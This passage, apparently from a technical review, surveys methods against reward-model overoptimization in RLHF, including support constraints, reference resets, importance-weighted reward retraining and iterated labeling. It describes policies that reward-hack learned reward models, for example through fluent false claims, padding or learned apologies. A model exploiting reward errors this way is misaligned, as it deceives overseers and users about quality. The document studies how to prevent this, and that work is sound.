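With ordinary values, the policy's average is 2.12, so training makes the marker more likely and the other two tokens less likely. Under BSPO the average is −2.08, and training does the opposite. Once the policy stops writing the marker, the average is 1.15, and training adjusts the probabilities of the other two tokens as it would have without the constraint.

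Supported tokens therefore regain their ordinary values only gradually. Early in training, the token before this choice is worth −2.08 instead of 2.12, because it can lead to a footnote. Dai and colleagues prove that a supported token's value never exceeds its ordinary value and equals it once the policy generates only supported tokens. They also prove that an idealized version of the algorithm keeps improving until it reaches the supported policy that is best according to the reward model. The proof therefore doesn't protect against the reward model's errors on supported responses.

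The published algorithm applies a weaker penalty than the table suggests. PPO usually evaluates a token by blending value estimates from many later positions, and BSPO assigns −15 only to the position right after the unsupported token. With the blending parameter at 0.95, a common choice, that position gets 5% of the weight. The marker's estimated value would then fall from 6.0 to about 5.0, which is still the highest of the three. The penalty would add up over many unsupported tokens in a response, and in Dai and colleagues' experiments it was enough to keep them rare.

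### Experiments with mismatched data

Dai and colleagues trained a gold reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, on 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They used it to relabel 30,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those pairs. The starting policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. UltraFeedback's responses came from 17 models, so Alpaca-7B could have written at most a small share of them, which made it a poor match for the feedback data as a reference.

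To test whether support predicts accuracy, they collected the responses that the policy wrote during ordinary PPO training. They classified a response as unsupported if it contained any unsupported token, then paired each response with one from the initial policy. The table shows how often the proxy and the gold model agreed on which response in each pair was better.

| PPO run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
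|---|---|---|
| First | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| Second | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| Third | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The paper's main text reports the first run, which had the largest gap. The average gap was 14 points. Accuracy on supported responses was close to the proxy's accuracy on held-out data.

BSPO reached a higher gold reward than ordinary PPO, PPO with a KL penalty and three other methods at all three proxy sizes. Its gold reward was still rising at KL distances where runs with a KL penalty had already failed. This is good evidence that distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where this reward model works, but weaker evidence that support is the right guide, since Gao and colleagues had already found that the safe KL distance varies between training methods.

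The results held up when Dai and colleagues added 15% label noise and when they switched to AlpacaFarm, another instruction dataset. In their tests, DPO won 62% of comparisons with ordinary PPO but only 26% of those with BSPO.

Most of these results use labels from the gold model, which is more consistent than people. A more realistic test used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback itself, with GPT-4o comparing the policies. The test included a method that gives each response the lowest score from several reward models.

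| Method | Win rate against the initial policy, step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Most pessimistic of several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The win rates are consistent with a test set of 252 prompts, which would make the standard error about 3 points. BSPO's lead at step 158 is therefore convincing, but its improvement between the two checkpoints could be noise. No people judged the responses, and the judge, GPT-4o, is closely related to GPT-4, which labeled UltraFeedback. The test also didn't compare BSPO with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether a support constraint beats a KL penalty outside the gold-model setup.

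### Support or optimization pressure?

The stage of training could also explain the accuracy gap between supported and unsupported responses. Unsupported responses became more common as PPO training went on, and a reward model becomes less reliable as a policy optimizes against it. Suppose the reward model's accuracy depends only on the stage of training, and is 80% early on, when 10% of responses are unsupported, and 55% later, when 70% are. Pooling equal numbers of responses from both stages would give an accuracy of 74% on supported responses and 58% on unsupported ones, almost exactly the published result, even though support has no effect on accuracy in this example.

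Length could produce a similar pattern. If each token of an ordinary response has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, 10% of 100-token responses contain at least one such token, compared with 26% of 300-token responses. Responses in the PPO runs grew almost to the maximum length, and reward models often score long answers too highly. The team also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes rare tokens more common.

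The team found that unsupported tokens became more common when other methods overoptimized and stayed rare under BSPO. This doesn't show that those tokens caused the errors, because BSPO penalizes them directly and would keep them rare either way. A better test would compare supported and unsupported responses of similar length and proxy score from the same checkpoint. The training results are more persuasive, since penalizing unsupported tokens raised the gold reward, but a penalty that only slowed optimization or shortened responses might have produced some of the same gain.

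### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar responses

A response can pass the token test and still be unlike anything in the feedback data. If each of its 100 tokens has a μ̂ just above 0.0001, the whole response has an estimated probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, compared with about 10⁻⁵² if each token had a probability of 0.3. The threshold therefore puts almost no useful limit on the density ratio between the policy and μ for whole responses. Fluent falsehoods can pass easily, because a false claim to have checked a source can be made entirely of common words in a common order.

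The estimate μ̂ is also imperfect because it comes from a pretrained language model fine-tuned on a fairly small dataset. It may still give a high probability to text that is common on the web but absent from the feedback. The footnote example assumed that μ̂ had learned how rare footnotes were in the data. If μ̂ had instead kept the pretrained model's probabilities, the marker might have avoided a large penalty.

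Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may be unreliable on every response to an unfamiliar prompt. The token test probably wouldn't detect this, since μ̂ can assign a fairly high probability to an ordinary sentence about drug doses even if the feedback data contain no medical questions.

The constraint also does not correct errors inside the support. Even on supported responses, the proxy disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time, and BSPO does not stop the policy from concentrating on those the proxy overrates. Dai and colleagues say they assume a well-trained reward model. Reducing these errors means changing the reward model itself, for example by reweighting its training data, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes.

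Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalize each unfamiliar response as a whole. They train the reward model to compress each response into a small set of features that predict preferences. They then penalize a response according to how far its features are from those of typical responses, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary together. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers by this measure.

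This approach can detect a strange response made of ordinary tokens, but it has the original mismatch because it measures distance from the supervised model's outputs. The penalty would discourage a response that is common in the feedback data if the supervised model rarely writes it. Developers could avoid this by measuring distance from the feedback responses instead, since the formula needs only a set of examples.

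A hard boundary can also exclude improvements just beyond it. Xu, Berg and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *GSBR*, a robotics paper. Their method applies no penalty inside the support and a penalty outside it that grows with distance. It raised the average success rate on 19 tasks from the starting policy's 33% to 95%. They measured support from the starting policy rather than from a reward model's training data. Robot actions also have a natural distance that tokens lack, so a similar penalty for text would need a measure of how different two responses are, such as the one Miao and colleagues use.

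### A replication with mixed results

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found no public code for BSPO, so they wrote their own version to compare with a new method, SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO doesn't need the feedback data. It builds on Dr.GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response to the other side of that average. If a small change would be enough, it reduces or reverses the response's influence on training.

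The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a gold model. The first four rows are for summarizing Reddit posts, and the last two are for AlpacaFarm.

| Policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
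| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

BSPO clearly beat Dr.GRPO for the two smaller summarization policies but did much worse for the two larger ones. On AlpacaFarm, it did slightly better than Dr.GRPO but left both policies worse than before training. The BSPO results in the last four rows come from single runs. BSPO's training steps took 25% to 32% longer than Dr.GRPO's, although Dai and colleagues had described the overhead as negligible.

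The larger summarization policies improved a lot without a support constraint, so for them the constraint may have blocked more good responses than bad ones. But Ono and colleagues sampled all of their feedback pairs from the supervised model they also used as the reference, so μ and π_ref were the same, and a KL penalty already measured distance from the feedback data. Their results cast doubt on BSPO as a general remedy for overoptimization, but their experiments didn't include a mismatch between μ and π_ref, where a support constraint has the clearest advantage.

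SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty either. When Ono and colleagues reduced the KL coefficient to 0.001 for Pythia 1B, the gold reward collapsed with and without SignCert-PO.

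## Updating the reward model and the reference together

The methods so far keep the reward model fixed and hold the policy near the reference or, in Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, near the feedback data. Developers can instead let the policy move and try to keep the reward model accurate on its new responses. They can collect new labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on the old labels with more weight on comparisons that resemble those responses, or move the reference so that the KL penalty measures distance from a recent policy. They often combine these methods. Only new labels add information about what raters prefer, and moving the reference doesn't change the reward model.

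### Moving the reference alone

Suppose developers train a policy, make the result the new reference, and train again with the same reward model and the same β. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that if every stage reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t stages is

π_t(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(t r(x,y)/β) / Z_t(x)

where π_ref is the original reference and Z_t(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A single stage with the coefficient β/t would produce the same policy. Moving the reference therefore lets the policy travel further, but toward the responses that the old scores favor.

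In the footnote example, the reference wrote footnoted answers 5% of the time, the reward model overrated them by 5, and a β of about 3.2 raised their share to 20%. The table continues the example for two more stages.

| Stage | Share of footnoted answers | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Reward model's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
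| 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.29 | 0.96 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.21 | 2.13 | 4.2 |

A developer who monitors only the KL from the latest reference never sees it exceed 0.3 nats, even after the reference has become a policy that mostly writes answers no rater has judged. Resetting the reference does make the problem easier to find. Fourteen samples from the policy after stage 1 have a 95% chance of including a footnoted answer, while the original reference needs 59 samples for the same chance. Each reset is therefore a good time to ask raters for a few comparisons.

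Huang and colleagues recommend resets because they help optimization. They prove that ordinary policy gradient training with a fixed reference can push the probability of the best responses close to zero even while the average reward rises. Training then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A strong penalty prevents this but normally keeps the policy from improving much, whereas resets let the small improvements add up. If each stage is solved exactly, the policy's average reward after t stages is within (β log C)/t of the best possible, where C is the average number of samples the original model needs to produce a top-scoring response.

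In Huang and colleagues' theory, the reward is the true objective. With a learned reward model, the top-scoring responses include the most overrated ones. Even very rare ones can be reached in fairly few stages, because the bound on the number of stages grows logarithmically with their rarity. If the original model writes them once in a million samples instead of once in a thousand, the bound only doubles.

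### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), combines resets with an attempt to correct the reward model. If a reward model is too simple to match raters' preferences on all responses, training it on the supervised model's responses gives the best fit for those responses. The best fit for a later policy's responses is usually different, and more data from the supervised model would not remove the difference.

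The correction is importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. With π₁ for the supervised model that wrote the responses and π for the current policy, each comparison gets the weight

w = [π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x)] / [π₁(y_w|x) π₁(y_l|x)]

The prompts and the raters' behavior are the same under both policies, so their probabilities cancel in w. If we multiply the usual loss on each old comparison by w and average the results, we get, in expectation, the loss on comparisons of the current policy's responses, without needing new labels.

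The weights can vary so much that a few comparisons dominate and the rest count for almost nothing. In Ackermann and colleagues' bound, the reward model's estimation error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so a maximum weight of 10 could require 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If the log ratio for a response is normally distributed, the 278,496 pairs in their language experiments carry about as much information as 5,100 unweighted pairs when the policy is 1 nat from the supervised model. At 5 nats they carry less information than one unweighted pair, and summarization policies often move tens of nats from the supervised model.

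Weighting also can't supply judgments that the data lack. If one response in 10,000 has footnotes, a dataset of 30,000 pairs contains about six responses with them. To match a policy that uses footnotes 20% of the time, those six would have to be weighted to count as 12,000.

In theory, the reward model should be reweighted after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They train the policy on 100,000 samples, compute the weights, retrain the reward model, and repeat. At each stage they also make the latest policy the KL reference, reasoning that the retrained reward model should be most accurate near that policy. They then reset the optimizer and PPO's value function, the network that predicts the reward a response will get. Retraining more often gave worse results, perhaps because a new value function is inaccurate at first.

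The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The Pythia 1B summarization results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7, 2.9 and 1.7 points for the last three columns. Every other row is a single run.

| Policy and task | Before RL | Standard RL | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
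| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat standard RL in every row, by a much larger margin for summaries than for chat. It also worked when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, with a win rate of 70.4% after three stages, compared with 57.0% for PPO. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549. The supervised model wrote all the feedback responses and was the first reference, so these experiments test how well the method handles policy drift, not a mismatch present from the start.

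### How much the weights contributed

An ablation with Pythia 1B and a single seed separates some of the changes.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function and optimizer resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 12.1 for the three-stage method and slightly more than 7.9 for the two-stage method. Most of the improvement in this run therefore required no correction to the reward model.

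The weights themselves make it doubtful that correction explains even the remainder. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them:

weight used = [w / (α + (1 − α)w)]^η, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.001

The fraction in brackets can't exceed 10, so the weight can't exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. The exponent also keeps the weight close to 1 even when the fraction is extremely small.

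| log w for a pair (nats) | Exact weight | Weight used |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 490 million | 1.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.990 |
| −100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.905 |

If the current policy is e^100 times less likely than the supervised model to write a pair, that pair still counts about 90% as much as the pairs the policy favors most, so the retrained reward model minimizes almost the same loss as the original. Ackermann and colleagues say the exponent roughly averages the ratio over tokens, but averaging over two 106-token responses would require an exponent of about 0.005.

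If the weights were responsible for the results, flattening them less should change the results consistently. In single runs with exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.4% with no trend. These settings differ a lot, since an exponent of 0.03 without the cap gives a pair at −100 nats a weight of 0.05.

The remaining gain may also arise because a freshly trained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes from the old one, even on the same data. A policy that had learned to exploit the old one would then lose part of its advantage. Retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1 would test this, but the ablation has no such run. Chance could also account for much of the remaining gain. PPO's win rate was 59.6% in this ablation and 64.4% in the comparison of exponents. That 4.8-point difference is larger than the 4.2 points between the new-reference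 run and the full method.

The benefit of the new reference isn't fully explained either. Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty, and with exact optimization two resets would be equivalent to dividing β by three. When Ackermann and colleagues tried different values of β for ordinary PPO, the gold reward improved but didn't match that of the full method. This result fits Huang and colleagues' argument that resets make optimization easier, though their proofs concern idealized algorithms.

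Importance weighting has better support in a toy problem where responses are points in a plane and the reward model is a tiny network. Ackermann and colleagues used exact weights in this setting, and the retrained reward model became more accurate near the current policy. Training got close to the best policy, while standard PPO stalled. The theory works when the weights are usable, but there is little evidence so far that they are for language models.

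The method also needs π₁(y|x), the probability of each response under the model that produced it. Developers can compute this if they sampled the data from their own supervised model and kept that model's parameters. They can't compute it for Reddit summaries or for the GPT-4 responses in UltraFeedback. Weighting by π without dividing by π₁, as Weighted Preference Optimization does for DPO, gives a correct adjustment only if the original model assigned equal probability to every response. So developers can't use importance weighting in many of the cases where μ and π_ref differ most.

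### New labels on the current policy

Retraining the reward model on new labels does not require density ratios. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches while it improved the chat model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) lists Llama 2 among the projects that periodically retrained their reward models on the active policy's output. Ziegler and colleagues had already retrained their reward model 19 times in 2019. But none of these projects was designed to show which parts of the procedure matter.

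Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran that experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, low enough to let policies move very far from the reference. They ran nearly all configurations with eight seeds.

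In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive at those distances, provided each round's policy started again from the supervised model. It did so even when the reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round. This is good evidence that new labels help because of which responses they cover, not just because there are more of them.

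Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Quantity probably explains part of the advantage, because by round four this design had four times as many labels as a single round provides. A single round's 1,000 comparisons are also fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four under every design.

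Wolf and colleagues also tested where each round's policy should start. Continuing from the previous round's policy, and measuring KL from it, did worst. The average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because the policy's outputs had become too similar for PPO to learn much from them. Starting partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy led to steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimized runs still didn't recover.

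The best design in this study therefore changed the reward model and left the reference alone, while in Ackermann and colleagues' ablation, moving the reference provided most of the gain. The most likely reason is the state of the policy at the time of the reset. Ackermann and colleagues used a β of 0.05, 500 times Wolf and colleagues' value, and reset to policies that had roughly stopped improving but had not collapsed. Wolf and colleagues' policies had often already collapsed, and a penalty centered on a collapsed policy keeps training close to it. *ARMOR* (2026), which stabilizes reasoning training with samples from an earlier "anchor" version of the policy, similarly found that starting from an anchor at peak performance led to a markedly higher final level than starting from one whose performance had already dropped, though both improved.

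Gauthier and colleagues argue that new labels can also create a harmful loop. Standard algorithms treat the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's outputs determine its next training data. If the policy exploits an error in the reward model, the new data concentrate on responses that exploit it, and a reward model with too little capacity may fit them without learning what was wrong. In their small simulations, this failure was most likely when the reward model couldn't represent the true reward, and a larger reward model often helped considerably.

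Their remedy adjusts the policy's reward for its effect on the next reward model. A practical version compares the scores that two successive reward models give a response. If retraining lowered the score, the response was probably overrated, and the method penalizes it. They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, using another language model to supply preferences and training only the reward model's final layer. The adjusted policy won 54.6% of decided comparisons with standard iterated training, but 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties. A version that used the labeler's preferences to compute the penalty won 63.2%. The practical version has a small effect, and a reward model with one trainable layer is close to the worst case for this problem. Keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, is a simpler precaution.

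### Adapting the reward model without labels

The current policy's responses are very easy to generate, so it would be useful to adapt a reward model to them without anyone having to judge them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method called DIAL that uses labeled comparisons from a source domain and unlabeled responses from a target domain. One output layer of the network learns the source preferences, and another, the critic, estimates how much the network's internal representations differ between the two domains. Training adjusts those representations so that the critic can't distinguish the domains, while keeping the reward accurate on the source.

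The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance W₁, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that

error on the target ≤ error on the source + (K/2) × W₁(source, target)

where K limits how fast the reward can change between similar inputs. Unlike a density ratio, W₁ stays finite when the target contains responses that never occur in the source.

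They tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter model.

| Shift from source to target | Source labels only | DIAL | Labels on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62.1% | 66.1% | About 66% |
| Formal text to noisy internet posts (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | About 73% |
| Ten labeled examples to a full safety dataset (accuracy) | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

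DIAL did very well when the target was the same material in another language. On long essays, where the task itself changes, it recovered little of the gap and did about as well as an older method that adds ordinary language-model training on the source.

None of these shifts resembles a policy drifting during training. A translated answer is about as good as the original, so it is reasonable to give the two similar representations in the reward model. But when a policy exploits a reward model, its responses differ from the old ones partly because they are worse. Matching the representations could then erase the features that distinguish a padded or falsely confident answer from a good one. If those features don't affect the source preferences, the labeled data doesn't prevent this.

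Labeling the policy's responses automatically has had mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented a method that samples ten responses per prompt and, if at least four agree in meaning, treats one from the largest group as better than one from outside it. This did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. Agreement is a plausible sign that an answer to a factual question is correct, but it is weak evidence that one summary is better than another, and if the policy has learned a bad habit, its responses will agree because they share it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead adapts the reward model to the policy's changing internal states. It describes a run that collapsed after the policy learned to apologize because the reward model scored apologies highly. Internal states may help flag such behavior, but someone still has to judge that it is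 bad.

### Resets when a program checks the answer

Reference resets are most common in reasoning training, where a program can score the responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on math, coding and logic problems, with rewards for correct answers and formatting. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference with the latest policy. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so the KL penalty used about 26 different references, and its coefficient was only 0.001. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

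ProRL, another 2025 method for long reasoning runs, also resets the reference periodically. Huang and colleagues report that its developers did this because the KL penalty could come to dominate the loss and slow learning. Ackermann and colleagues say ProRL's resets are the same as the new-reference run in their ablation. *ARMOR* compared resetting every 80, 120 and 160 steps, and all three reached a higher level than never resetting.

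These results are weak evidence about resets with a learned reward model, because their reward came from a program that compares a final answer with the correct one. The program has no training data for the policy to drift away from when the reference moves. It can still accept wrong answers, and training can make those more common, but its rule doesn't become less reliable merely because the responses look unfamiliar. The KL penalty in such runs mainly keeps learning stable, and a recent policy can be as good a reference for that as the original one.

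DeepSeek treated learned rewards much more cautiously. It avoided them for reasoning problems because policies had exploited them in long runs, and because retraining a reward model takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline. For general helpfulness and safety, DeepSeek had no program that could score responses, so it trained reward models, including one on 66,000 pairs labeled by an earlier DeepSeek model. It used these rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. Limiting exposure is crude, but like early stopping, it works even when no one knows where the reward model fails.

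### Training with no KL penalty

Some recent systems are trained without a KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the KL coefficient β to zero in the final recipe.

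These developers still limit how fast the policy changes, but they measure the change from the policy that generated the current batch of samples. In large systems, that policy can be several updates old, and the software that generates text can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. The errors build up in long tasks. TMax's training became more unstable beyond about ten turns and showed no such problem below five. A common remedy is to ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ too much.

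Such a limit keeps the gradient estimates sound, but it doesn't hold the policy near a fixed reference. The sampling policy moves with training, so the limit acts like a reference that resets at almost every step. This is reasonable with a reliable verifier but risky with a learned reward model, because the policy can drift arbitrarily far from the feedback data through small steps that each look safe.

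Training on a learned reward without a KL penalty is possible if something else compensates for the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a method that adds a bonus to responses that score well but that the policy rarely writes. Suppose three responses score 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the policy writes them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time, and the method allows for a total error of 0.5. It subtracts 0.5 times each probability from the score, which leaves 0.55, 0.875 and −0.025, and gives a bonus of 0.5 to the second response because it now ranks highest. The policy therefore spreads probability across the two high-scoring responses instead of relying completely on the 0.1 difference between their scores. This method, which hedges against regret, reached a gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and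 1.27 for GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt.

The method still uses KL to set how much error to allow for as the policy drifts. If the starting policy's responses were outside the tested region, this allowance can be too small from the first step.
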